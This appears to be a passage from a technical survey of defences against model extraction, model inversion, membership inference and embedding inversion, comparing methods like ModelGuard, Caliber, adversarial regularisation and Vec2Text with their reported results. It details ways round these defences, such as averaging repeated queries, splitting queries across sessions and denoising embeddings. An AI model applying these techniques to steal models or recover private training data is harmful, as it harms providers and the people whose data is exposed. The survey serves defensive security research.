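Suppose the first "dog" answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the budget is 1. For another picture, the model computes (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The distance is 0.4, which is within the budget, so the second user also receives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An attacker can't distinguish the two pictures from their scores, however many times they repeat the queries. Returning the nearest vector on the list would be more accurate, but the answer to a repeated query could then change as the list grew, which would reveal that the original scores lay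 near a boundary between two groups.

A simpler version, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker will not correct the scores. It chooses the most damaging answer within the budget.

### Undoing the distortion

The easiest way around a distortion that preserves the top label is to use only that label. Lee and colleagues tried this against reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10, and the copy's agreement rose from 40% to 78%. An attacker with undistorted scores could reach the same level with 4,800 queries instead of 19,200, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries needed. Orekondy and colleagues found that using only the top label almost completely defeated a version of prediction poisoning that never changes that label. The ordinary version, which sometimes changes it, still reduced the copy's accuracy by nine points.

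Attackers can also try to recover the original scores. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to do this from 16,670 pairs of original and altered answers, but the resulting copy agreed with the model on only 22% of images. They concluded that an attacker could do no better than use the labels.

Tang and colleagues tested stronger attacks. In one, called D-DAE, the attacker trains small models, applies the known defence to their outputs, and trains a network to turn the altered scores back into the originals. In another, the partial Bayes attack, the attacker builds a lookup table by applying the defence to many possible score vectors, then averages those that produce the answer received.

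The table shows the accuracy of copies of a bird classifier that was itself 82.2% accurate. The attacker used KnockoffNets with 50,000 images. Most of the defences had a distortion budget of about 1 and had to keep the top label.

| Defence | Scores as returned | Top label only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 0 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 71.4% | 1.04 |
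| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 1.88 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% | 1.00 |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 1.00 |
| Returning only the label | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% | 1.99 |

The partial Bayes results, which look very bad for every distortion except ModelGuard-S, are a worst case. To limit the table's size, Tang and colleagues filled it with vectors close to the true scores, which a real attacker would not know. This probably explains how the attack could recover those scores even from adaptive misinformation, whose wrong answers are meant to be unrelated to them.

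D-DAE is a fairer test, because it needs only knowledge of the defence. Against it, reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning kept the copy about ten points below the undefended result. Returning only the label protected the model more. The best attack on that defence averaged the answers to several slightly shifted or rotated versions of each image, and its copy reached 53.3%, 18 points below the undefended result. A provider that used either of the two older distortions at this strength would therefore have been better protected by returning only the label.

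ModelGuard-S protects nearly as well as returning only the label, while still giving users some information about confidence. The budget determines how useful that information is. A budget of 1, half the maximum, would allow an original answer of (0.9, 0.1, 0) to come back as (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The clinic's software would then send many clear scans to a specialist.

### Where the trade-off is worst

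*D-ADD* (2025) points out that a provider that distorts every answer must keep the distortion mild enough for honest users, which limits the protection. If the top label has to stay correct, the provider can at most make the other scores worthless to an attacker. The benefit then depends on how much an attacker would have learned from those scores beyond the label.

Distorting the scores hinders copying much less on some tasks than on others. With the best attack in each case, ModelGuard-S reduced the accuracy of copies by about 16 points on bird species, 8 points on photographs of 256 kinds of object, 6 points on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the pattern, since there are more classes of object than of bird. Many bird species look alike, so a copy probably learns more from the runner-up scores for birds than from those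 for unrelated objects.

To go beyond this limit, a provider has to give some users wrong labels. This does little harm to honest users only if the provider can identify attackers, either from their inputs, as adaptive misinformation tries to do, or from their accounts.

### Caliber

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, take the second approach, adding random noise only to the logits of accounts that a separate detector has flagged as suspicious. The provider can then act on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

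The same amount of noise affects some architectures much more than others. Suppose one model's top logit is typically 10 above the next, and another's is 1 above. If the provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every logit, the top two classes swap places about 0.02% of the time in the first model and 36% of the time in the second. Wang and colleagues note that gaps can differ this much between two image models trained for the same task.

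They therefore divide the noise variance σ² by the square of the model's median gap S:

v = σ² / S²

On this scale, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for all the models tested. A provider can choose a target, such as three quarters of normal accuracy, and use the curve to find how much noise it needs. Fitting the curve to each model separately gave average errors between 0.6% and 1.4% of the target. A single curve shared across models was less reliable, with average errors of 3.7% to 8.8% on architectures left out of the fit.

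Wang and colleagues then trained copies on the noisy scores. On CIFAR-100, the noise reduced the original model's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. The accuracy of three copies with different architectures fell from about 60% to between 49.3% and 51.5%. All three were more accurate than the noisy service they had learned from, because training on many examples averages out part of the noise.

They also used a language model with 7 billion parameters to teach three smaller ones to answer multiple-choice questions:

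| Student's size | Before distillation | After learning from clean scores | After learning from noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

The noise was again set to keep about three quarters of the teacher's accuracy. It removed the whole benefit of distillation for the two larger students, though that benefit had been only three or four points. With milder noise that kept 95% of the teacher's accuracy, these two students learned almost as much as they did from clean scores.

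An attacker can remove most of the effect of fresh noise by sending the same image repeatedly and averaging the scores. In a separate run on CIFAR-100, sending each image once gave a copy with 50.0% accuracy. Sending each image 16 times raised this to 60.4%, close to the 60.5% without noise. With noise derived from the input, the copy's accuracy was only 50.3% after 16 repeats. The attacker could still send slightly different versions of each image, each of which would receive its own noise, but Wang and colleagues did not test that attack.

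The harm to honest users depends on the detector. A user flagged by mistake would lose a quarter of the model's accuracy, possibly without knowing it. Wang and colleagues advise providers to let users appeal and not to use the method in safety-critical services.

### Why text leaves little to distort

All these methods rely on many different score vectors having the same top label, which lets a provider distort the scores without changing the label. Text doesn't allow this, because a user who asks a chatbot for a sum, a diagnosis or a piece of code reads the same words that a student model would learn from. Replacing words with synonyms hardly affects what the student learns, and changing the substance makes the answer wrong.

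*JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that grade other models' writing. The attacker has the judge score individual answers, then converts the scores into comparisons and rankings without further queries. Sun, Lin and colleagues suggest that ModelGuard's approach could still protect log-probabilities where an interface returns them, since the provider could alter those without changing the text. But the attack needs only the grades, and a provider that shifted them would distort what customers pay for.

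Providers can still alter the reasoning text that accompanies an answer or retrain the teacher to resist distillation. They can also keep the answers accurate while influencing what the attacker asks next.

### A honeypot of useless knowledge

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) designed a trap for attackers whose software picks new questions from the names and terms in earlier answers. For each subject, they prepared about 1,500 true but useless topics, such as obsolete medical theories. Each topic's answer mentions three other topics.

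The service scores each session for signs of extraction, such as long queries, words like "define" and "explain", and sustained activity. Once the score exceeds the threshold, the service adds a sentence to each normal answer mentioning one of the useless topics. The attacker's software asks about that topic, receives an answer that mentions more useless topics, and uses up its queries on material that doesn't help the copy.

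In the main experiment, the attacker sent 500 queries to GPT-4.1 and trained a copy based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five tests in medicine, finance and law, the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. Dai and Dong also tried a conventional output distortion for comparison. It reduced average agreement only to 42.6% and lowered accuracy for honest users by 2.1%. On one financial test, it raised the copy's agreement from 28.4% to 33.7%.

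The honeypot didn't flag any of 8,242 ordinary test questions, but heavy legitimate users came close to the threshold of 0.6, with a 95th-percentile score as high as 0.57. A flagged user would still receive the normal answer, with an irrelevant sentence added at the end.

The trap works best against the kind of attacker it was designed for. On medical questions, it reduced that attacker's agreement by about eight points, but it had almost no effect on attackers who used a fixed list of questions. The detector resets every session, and when the attacker divided the 500 queries among 20 sessions, the reduction shrank to 1.1 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, so the defence may have had no effect.

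## Does training against adversarial examples hide a model's features or expose them?

A provider can change the model itself instead of restricting its responses. Robust training makes a classifier harder to fool with slightly altered inputs, but in several experiments it also made image classifiers easier to copy, or made it easier to recover recognisable pictures of what they had learned. Most of the evidence about recovering pictures comes from attackers who already have the model's weights, and some of it depends on how researchers judge the pictures.

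### What robust training changes

Robust training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

Here x is a training image, y its correct label and δ an alteration to the image. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Finding the worst alteration exactly is too hard, so developers approximate it with several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice for ε is 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

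Adversarial training might plausibly protect a model, because an attacker with query access often alters an input slightly and watches how the response changes, and a robust model's responses change less. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a defence based on this idea, which gives all inputs in a small neighbourhood the same released prediction. This removes the signal that both score-based and label-only inversion rely on.

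Adversarial training may do harm because it changes which features a model learns. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by two measurements. One is a visible shape, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs but is wrong in 10% of pictures. The other is a faint texture, which is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs and is always right. A classifier that uses only the texture is 100% accurate, so ordinary training favours it. But an adversary who can change each measurement by 0.03 can reverse the texture in every picture, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to zero. A classifier that uses only the shape stays at 90%, so adversarial training favours the shape.

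An attacker who has the weights can start from a blank picture and repeatedly change it to raise the "cat" score. This produces a picture of a cat with the shape classifier, but only texture that means nothing to a person with the texture classifier. Researchers call features like the shape "robust" and features like the texture "non-robust". Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that non-robust features are real patterns that help a model classify new images, even though people can't see them.

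### Recognisable pictures from CIFAR-10

*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) compared three classifiers of small photographs from CIFAR-10. Two had ordinary training. One of these reached 82.2% accuracy, and the other, a wide ResNet, reached 84.9%. The third classifier had the same wide ResNet architecture but was robustly trained on images altered by up to 10 brightness steps, and it reached 78.5%.

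Each model was attacked in three ways, all of which require gradients computed from the weights. The simplest attack starts from a plain grey image and follows the gradient of the target class's logit. The second does this at several resolutions, from coarse to fine, which discourages fine noise. The third trains an image generator to make realistic pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class.

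With the simplest attack, the ordinary wide ResNet classified the image as a bird after 3 steps, but the picture was full of repeating, fractal-like patterns. The robust model took 1,136 steps and produced a clearer picture of a single bird. Working at several resolutions improved the pictures from the ordinary models but not those from the robust one. When the generator attacked an ordinary model, it learned to add a little noise that fooled the classifier, so its pictures mostly reflected the attacker's own images.

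Mejia and colleagues judged the pictures mainly by eye. They also measured the pixel distance from each reconstruction to the training image that the attacked model treated as most similar. The average was 82.4 for the robust wide ResNet, 97.1 for the ordinary wide ResNet and 132.5 for the other ordinary model. The gap between the two wide ResNets is modest, and it comes from a single robust model. A small distance doesn't show that an attack has recovered a particular photograph, because a picture of a typical bird will resemble some bird in the training set.

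Details that the classifier didn't need stayed hidden. Dogs appeared against plain contrasting colours, because the dogs in the training set had varied backgrounds. Boats, however, appeared on water and planes against blue sky.

### Copies from fewer queries

Robust training can also help an attacker who has no access to the weights. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied ordinary and robust classifiers with KnockoffNets, the attack that queries a service with unrelated images. They used the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table shows the accuracy of copies of the SVHN classifiers. The originals were all between 96.1% and 96.6% accurate.

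| Training of the original | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.2% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Robust, one-step alterations, ε = 0.10 | 62.9% | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| Robust, one-step alterations, ε = 0.15 | 61.5% | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| Robust, multi-step alterations, ε = 0.05 | 63.1% | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Robust, multi-step alterations, ε = 0.10 | 65.4% | 76.3% | 85.7% |

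With 15,000 queries, the best copy of a robust model was 8 percentage points more accurate than the copy of the ordinary model. With 50,000, the largest gap was 2.5 points, and one robust model was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Fidelity followed the same pattern. Across all three collections, the largest gain was a factor of about 1.2.

Khaled and colleagues made their robust models by adding altered images to the training set and retraining, so these models learned from more images than the ordinary ones did. Some of the difference may come from the extra data. The copies also inherited some of the originals' resistance to adversarial examples, so a thief gets a more robust model without doing any robust training.

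### A small bound helped and a larger one hurt

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, studied an inversion attack in which the attacker trains a network to turn a classifier's list of class scores back into an image. To reconstruct a particular private image, the attacker needs the scores the classifier gave that image, but not the classifier's weights.

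Zhou and colleagues improved this attack by training the network partly on adversarial examples, which reveal the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. Such examples are harder to find for a robust classifier, so they expected robust training to weaken the attack. They tested this on MNIST, with a classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 and an attacker who had only images of the digits 5 to 9.

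Robust training with a bound of 0.02 reduced the share of reconstructions that another classifier recognised correctly, and some reconstructions of the digit 1 looked like a 7. With larger bounds, though, the share could rise above that for an undefended model. Raising the bound from 0.02 to 0.3 increased the share from 83.9% to 93.2% for the older attack and from 97.7% to 98.1% for the improved one. At 0.3, reconstructions of the digit 2 looked more like the originals than those from the undefended classifier did.

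The suggested explanation is that a robust classifier reacts less to noise, so an attacker can more easily train a model that imitates it. This could also explain why Khaled and colleagues needed fewer queries, but neither group tested it directly. Handwritten digits are also so simple that the result may not carry over to photographs.

A related risk is membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training set. Khaled and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal, who found that robust training increased this risk.

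### Faces and the features behind them

Many defences against inversion rest on the idea that a model leaks because it keeps too much information about its training images. Others try to disrupt the attacker's search. Five defences are important in the newer experiments:

- MID penalises the model for passing information about the input image to its later layers.
- BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the images and the model's intermediate results, while rewarding dependence between those results and the labels.
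- TL-DMI starts with a model that has already learned from public images and trains only its later layers on the private ones.
- NegLS makes the model overconfident, which disrupts the gradients that an attacker follows.
- Trap-MID plants a trigger pattern for each class, so that an attack tends to find the trigger instead of the person's face.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested such defences on face classifiers. Its main attack, PPA, searches the output of a generator trained on public photographs, as the label-only attack on faces does, but uses the classifier's weights to calculate which change to the face would best raise the target person's score. "Leakage" here means the share of reconstructed faces that a separate recognition model, the evaluator, matches to the right person.

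Three experiments cast doubt on the idea that stored information causes leakage. The first changed BiDO's settings so that its own measure of dependence fell from about 74 to between 1 and 9 at three of the four layers measured. Yet leakage was higher, at 81.5% compared with 78.0% under BiDO's usual settings.

In the second, Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels, which forced a model to memorise its training images one by one. The attack failed completely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack searches for what the images in a class have in common, and randomly chosen faces share very little.

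For the third, they deleted about 98% of the pixels in every training image. Leakage was 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a similarly accurate model trained on the full images. The generator already encodes a lot about what faces look like, so it may need little information from the classifier to fill in the rest.

Torp and colleagues found that the models' sensitivity to tiny alterations predicted leakage better. TL-DMI, for example, lowered leakage from 88.2% to 19.0%, and lowered accuracy under alterations of up to 0.0005 from 89.9% to zero. Across 18 models, some undefended and others with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, an equation based on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under three sizes of alteration predicted leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, an equation with five coefficients can fit 18 models closely without working as well on others.

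### Anti-adversarial training

To test whether non-robust features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues reversed robust training. They take a photograph of one person, add a faint alteration that makes the model see someone else, and train the model to give the second person's name. Robust training would teach it to keep giving the first. The new objective is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · min L(θ, x + δ, y′)

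where y′ is the second person and the minimum is over small alterations δ. The first term keeps the model accurate on normal photographs, and λ sets how strongly the second pushes it towards non-robust features.

They trained ten large networks, all ResNet-152s, using the new method on a randomly chosen half. Average leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%. In their main comparison, accuracy was 93.9% with the method and 95.8% for an undefended model.

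The defence made the model extremely fragile. Alterations of at most 0.00001 cut its accuracy to 11.9%, while the undefended model stayed at 96.0%. But an ordinary image file cannot represent alterations this small, which are about 1/400 of one brightness step. The undefended model was also fragile, and its accuracy fell to 12.2% under alterations of 0.0025 and to zero at 0.031. A provider with no robustness to lose might therefore accept the added fragility, but one that needs protection against altered images could not.

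The experiment is good evidence that pushing a model towards non-robust features hides faces from this attack. It doesn't show that robust training exposes them, because Torp and colleagues did not include robustly trained models.

### What happened when the attack adapted

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) added those models in their follow-up study, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They compared 13 training conditions: an undefended model, nine defences including anti-adversarial training, two strengths of robust training, and MixUp, a common technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. They used two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub and CelebA, and two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

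The first results contradicted the theory. With the standard attack on FaceScrub, leakage was 82.3% for the undefended model but 67.6% and 43.0% for the two robust ones. NegLS also appeared to protect faces well without making the model much more fragile.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the attack was failing for reasons unrelated to what the models had learned. PPA's loss function and step size had been tuned for ordinary models, and later researchers mostly kept those settings even when a defence changed the gradients. Smith and colleagues made the steps ten times as large and tried two other loss functions.

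One of these losses keeps the search moving when the classifier is already very confident. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the target person's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that person. This gradient approaches zero as p approaches 1, which happens early in the search if the model is overconfident. The alternative loss replaces the target of 1 with about 1.05. The gradient is then p − 1.05, which always has a magnitude of at least 0.05, so the search can continue to improve the face.

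The table shows leakage for ten of the 13 conditions on FaceScrub with ResNet-152. "Adapted attack" means the best result from the standard attack and its two modified versions. The robust evaluator is a second recognition model that was itself robustly trained.

| Training of the attacked model | Standard attack, standard evaluator | Adapted attack, standard evaluator | Standard attack, robust evaluator | Adapted attack, robust evaluator |
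|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% | 76.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% | 33.8% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% | 47.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% | 65.5% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% | 71.9% |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Robust, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% | 97.0% |
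| Robust, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% | 96.0% |

Leakage rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS and from 40.1% to 87.3% for Trap-MID. The Trap-MID figure is higher than the standard attack achieved against the undefended model. The researchers who introduced NegLS had tried larger steps and cross-entropy loss, but only separately. With ResNet-152, leakage rose in 25 of the 26 combinations of training condition and image collection. On CelebA, however, it rose only from 34.0% to 35.9% for NegLS.

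The same changes increased leakage for only 3 of the 13 conditions when applied to a second attack, IF-GMI, which also adjusts the generator's intermediate results. NegLS was again among them, with leakage rising from 8.7% to 53.2%. IF-GMI worked better with its original settings for most of the other 10, so an attacker has to choose changes that suit both the attack and the defence.

The adapted attack weakened every method in the table except anti-adversarial training. But the adaptations were generic, and neither paper describes an attack designed specifically for that defence.

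### The choice of evaluator

The same reconstructions from the more strongly trained robust model score 43.0% with the standard evaluator and 90.1% with the robust one. This is probably because the standard evaluator partly relies on non-robust features, which reconstructions from a robust model lack even when the face is clear. It may also identify a person from faint patterns in a picture that doesn't look like them.

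Whether robust training seems to protect faces depends on the evaluator. Both robust models leak less than the undefended one according to the standard evaluator, even under the adapted attack, but more according to the robust evaluator. The robust evaluator may be biased towards robust models, just as the standard one is biased towards ordinary models, and Smith and colleagues don't treat either as the true measure of leakage.

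A third measure, the distance between reconstructed and real faces according to another recognition network, FaceNet, gives mixed results. On FaceScrub, the best reconstructions from the undefended model were closer to the real faces (0.712) than those from the two robust models (0.758 and 0.829). On CelebA, one robust model was slightly closer than the undefended model and the other was further away. Asking people to identify the faces would give more direct evidence.

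### How well robustness predicts leakage

When Smith and colleagues applied the original equation from Torp and colleagues to 32 models not used to fit it, the pseudo-R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317. A new version of the equation, with the adapted attack and the robust evaluator, reached 0.740 on the same models.

Part of that improvement came from refitting the equation to a slightly different set of 16 models. This alone raised the pseudo-R² to 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator. Adapting only the attack raised it to 0.655, changing only the evaluator raised it to 0.701, and doing both raised it to 0.740. The rise from 0.598 to 0.740 is therefore the fairest estimate of the corrections' effect. The typical error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points, still too large to rank similar defences reliably.

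Making a model fragile is not enough to hide what it has learned, and models with nearly the same robustness can leak very different amounts. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, TL-DMI and Trap-MID both had zero accuracy under alterations of 0.0005, and 83.6% and 85.6% respectively under alterations of 0.00001. The adapted attack identified 45.9% of faces for TL-DMI and 87.3% for Trap-MID. MixUp was also very fragile and leaked 90.6%.

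The overall relationship may arise because the attack can only move between faces its generator can produce. The generator can follow the classifier's gradient when it points towards changes in eyes, noses and face shapes, but when it points towards invisible noise, most of it is useless to the attacker. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, a score for how well the gradient matched directions the generator could follow averaged 0.42 and 0.39 for the robust models and 0.14 for the undefended one. However, the score predicted leakage poorly across the 32 models, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085. Trap-MID had one of the lowest scores during the standard attack but leaked heavily once the attack changed.

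### Attackers without the weights

The main limit of the face experiments is that the attacker computes gradients from the model's weights. The experiments show what a stolen or openly published model could reveal, but a commercial service that returns only scores or labels doesn't give users those gradients.

There is less evidence for a similar effect under query access. Khaled and colleagues found that robust models were often easier to copy when the attacker had few queries, and Zhou and colleagues found that inversion could become either harder or easier, depending on the bound. An attacker could also copy a robust model and then invert the copy. The copies inherit the model's robustness, which suggests that they also rely on visible features and would be easier to invert, but Khaled and colleagues did not try this attack.

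All these experiments used image classifiers. Torp and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off applies to language models or image generators. The theory doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns features that people can see and input changes too small to notice, while a language model's user sends whole tokens. Robust training also wouldn't hide a language model's width from someone who can collect enough logits, because it doesn't change the length of the hidden state.

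## Can a model be trained against a simulated attacker?

A developer can train a model to leak less by penalising it whenever a simulated attacker infers a secret from its outputs. Robust training, by contrast, changes what a model leaks only as a side effect. Researchers have used simulated attackers to hide which records a model was trained on and to remove personal attributes from embeddings, and have used related methods to make models hard to copy. These defences usually reduce leakage, but new attackers have repeatedly recovered information that the simulated attacker could not.

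### The objective and one round of training

If θ stands for the model's weights and φ for the attacker's, the developer wants to

minimise over θ [ task loss(θ) − λ · min over φ of attacker loss(θ, φ) ]

The attacker's loss is high when it guesses the secret badly, so subtracting this loss rewards the model for confusing the attacker. The inner minimum means the model has to confuse the best possible attacker. Researchers call this a min-max objective because minimising the attacker's loss is the same as maximising its success.

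Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the model and the attacker take turns. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, used this method against membership inference. One round of their training has three steps:

1. The developer runs a batch of training records, and an equal batch of reference records from outside the training set, through the classifier.
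2. The attacker sees each record's scores and correct label, and estimates the probability h that the record is a training record. The developer adjusts the attacker's weights to improve these estimates, and repeats both steps several times.
3. The developer freezes the attacker, draws new training records, and adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the task loss plus λ · log h.

Suppose the classifier gives a training record's correct label a probability of 0.99, and the attacker assigns a probability h of 0.9 to the record being in the training set. If the classifier lowered its confidence to 0.6, the attacker could only guess, and h would fall to 0.5. The task loss would rise by 0.50, while log h would fall by 0.59. With λ = 3, the penalty falls by 1.76, which outweighs the rise in task loss, so training lowers the confidence. With λ = 0.5, it falls by only 0.29, and the classifier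 stays confident. Raising λ therefore gives more secrecy but less accuracy.

If training records receive a given set of scores with frequency p and other records receive it with frequency q, the best possible attacker estimates the probability that a record with those scores is a training record as p / (p + q). When both kinds of record receive every set of scores equally often, this estimate is always 0.5, and no attacker can do better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues argue that their training converges to this point if both networks have enough capacity.

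### Hiding who was in the training data

The table shows results on Purchase100, a set of shopping records that the classifier sorts into 100 types of buyer. Random guessing gives an attack accuracy of 50%.

| λ | Attack accuracy | Accuracy on new records | Accuracy on training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 67.6% | 80.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 57.0% | 78.3% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 77.4% | 96.7% |
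| 3 | 51.8% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 70.1% | 76.3% |

On hospital records, the defence reduced attack accuracy from 63% to 51% and the classifier's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

These figures imply a better attack. With λ = 3, the classifier is right on 92.2% of training records and 76.5% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "training record" whenever the classifier is right will therefore be correct on 92.2% of training records and 23.5% of new ones, or 57.9% overall. This is more accurate than the neural network's 51.8% and requires no training.

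Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, trained the same kind of defended classifier and tried several simple attacks. The most successful measures how uncertain the classifier is about the correct label and compares that uncertainty with a separate threshold for each class. It reached 59.5% on the shopping records and 58.6% on the hospital records.

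Part of the difference may come from how Nasr and colleagues measured success, which was to average the probability that the attacker assigned to the correct answer. An attacker that gave every training record a 0.52 probability of being in the training set, and every other record 0.48, would score only 52% on this measure, although a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two groups perfectly.

Song and Mittal also compared the defence with early stopping, which ends ordinary training sooner so that the model memorises less. On the shopping records, the early-stopped classifier was 76.4% accurate and the best attack on it was 59.2% accurate. With the defence, the figures were 76.6% and 59.5%. Training against the simulated attacker therefore had no clear advantage over early stopping on these records.

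MemGuard, a defence by Jia and colleagues, uses a simulated attacker after training. It adds noise to each answer until the simulated attacker's estimate is exactly 0.5, without changing the top label. Its designers reported attack accuracies of about 50%, but Song and Mittal reached 69.1% on location records and 74.2% on hospital records. Most of the original tests used attackers that did not account for the noise. The noise also cannot affect an attack that checks only whether the top label is right, and this attack alone reached 68.7% on the location records and 74.2% on the hospital records.

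### Removing an attribute from a representation

The developer of an embedding service might want to keep a text's meaning in the vector it returns but remove the writer's age or gender.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether training against a simulated attacker can remove demographic information from a model's internal vectors. They trained an encoder to turn tweets into vectors used either to judge sentiment or to detect whether the tweet originally mentioned another user. At the same time, an attacker tried to predict the writer's race (inferred from dialect), gender or age from the vector. The two groups for each attribute were equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time.

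During training, the attacker's accuracy fell to around 50%, which suggested the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | New attacker, ordinary encoder | New attacker, defended encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
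| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On new tweets, the attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy in the sentiment task, so more than half of its original advantage over guessing remained.

A simulated attacker can fail even when the information remains in the vector. In a simplified case, the first number in the vector is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the attacker learns that positive numbers mean the first group. The encoder can then swap the signs, which makes every guess wrong. The attacker learns the new rule, and the encoder swaps the signs again. Over many rounds the attacker is right half the time, but once the encoder stops changing, a new attacker can be right every time.

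Elazar and Goldberg found that new attackers could recover the attributes even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, which ruled out the explanation that it had merely memorised how to clean those tweets. They also found that tweets which consistently revealed the writer's race contained rarer words. The encoder had seen these words too few times to learn to hide that information.

Stronger simulated attackers did not stop the leak. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger networks, higher values of λ and several attackers at once. Using five attackers lowered the rate at which race could be recovered in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, larger attackers made the leak worse. A new attacker reached 60.6% when the encoder had been trained against the standard attacker, and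 between 63.8% and 69.4% when it had been trained against larger ones.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attribute such as age is only a small part of what an embedding contains. Someone who steals a company's database of embeddings may try to recover the original text from them.

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, trained an attacker on pairs of sentences and embeddings. The attacker had no access to the embedding model's weights but recovered the words of new sentences with F1 scores between 55 and 74 out of 100, depending on the model. They then trained two embedding models against a simulated attacker that predicted the words. Giving this attacker more weight in training (raising λ) weakened the attacks but also made the embeddings less useful for classifying text. Training against an attacker that guessed the author sharply reduced its success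 and hardly affected the embeddings' usefulness. Classifying questions or opinions requires much of a sentence's content but rarely its author's identity.

Later attacks recover whole sentences. Vec2Text, which John Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates a first guess at the text, then repeatedly embeds it, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and revises the guess. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes a version for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On instructions of 60 to 80 characters, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related ones and 24.5% of general ones.

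*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), a paper on image embeddings, describes training-time defences as having limited success and recommends processing embeddings after the model produces them. For text, the most common way to do this is to add random noise. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Morris and colleagues argued that a little noise would stop Vec2Text without greatly harming search.

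The noise disrupts Vec2Text because it affects both embeddings that the attack compares. Wang, Cui and colleagues calculated in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves a 768-dimensional embedding by about 0.28. The difference between two noisy embeddings is off by about 0.39. As the attack's guess at the text improves, the true difference shrinks until it is smaller than this error.

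Their own attack, DAEI, first trains a network to remove the noise. The attacker never sees the clean embedding z, only the noisy version y, so the network h cannot learn from the correct answers. It instead minimises an estimate of its own error:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

Here d is the number of dimensions, σ is the noise level, and div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. If the network returned its input unchanged, the first term would be zero and div h(y) would equal d, so the total would be dσ², the expected error of the noisy embedding. The network can therefore lower its estimated error only by removing noise. An attacker who doesn't know σ can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

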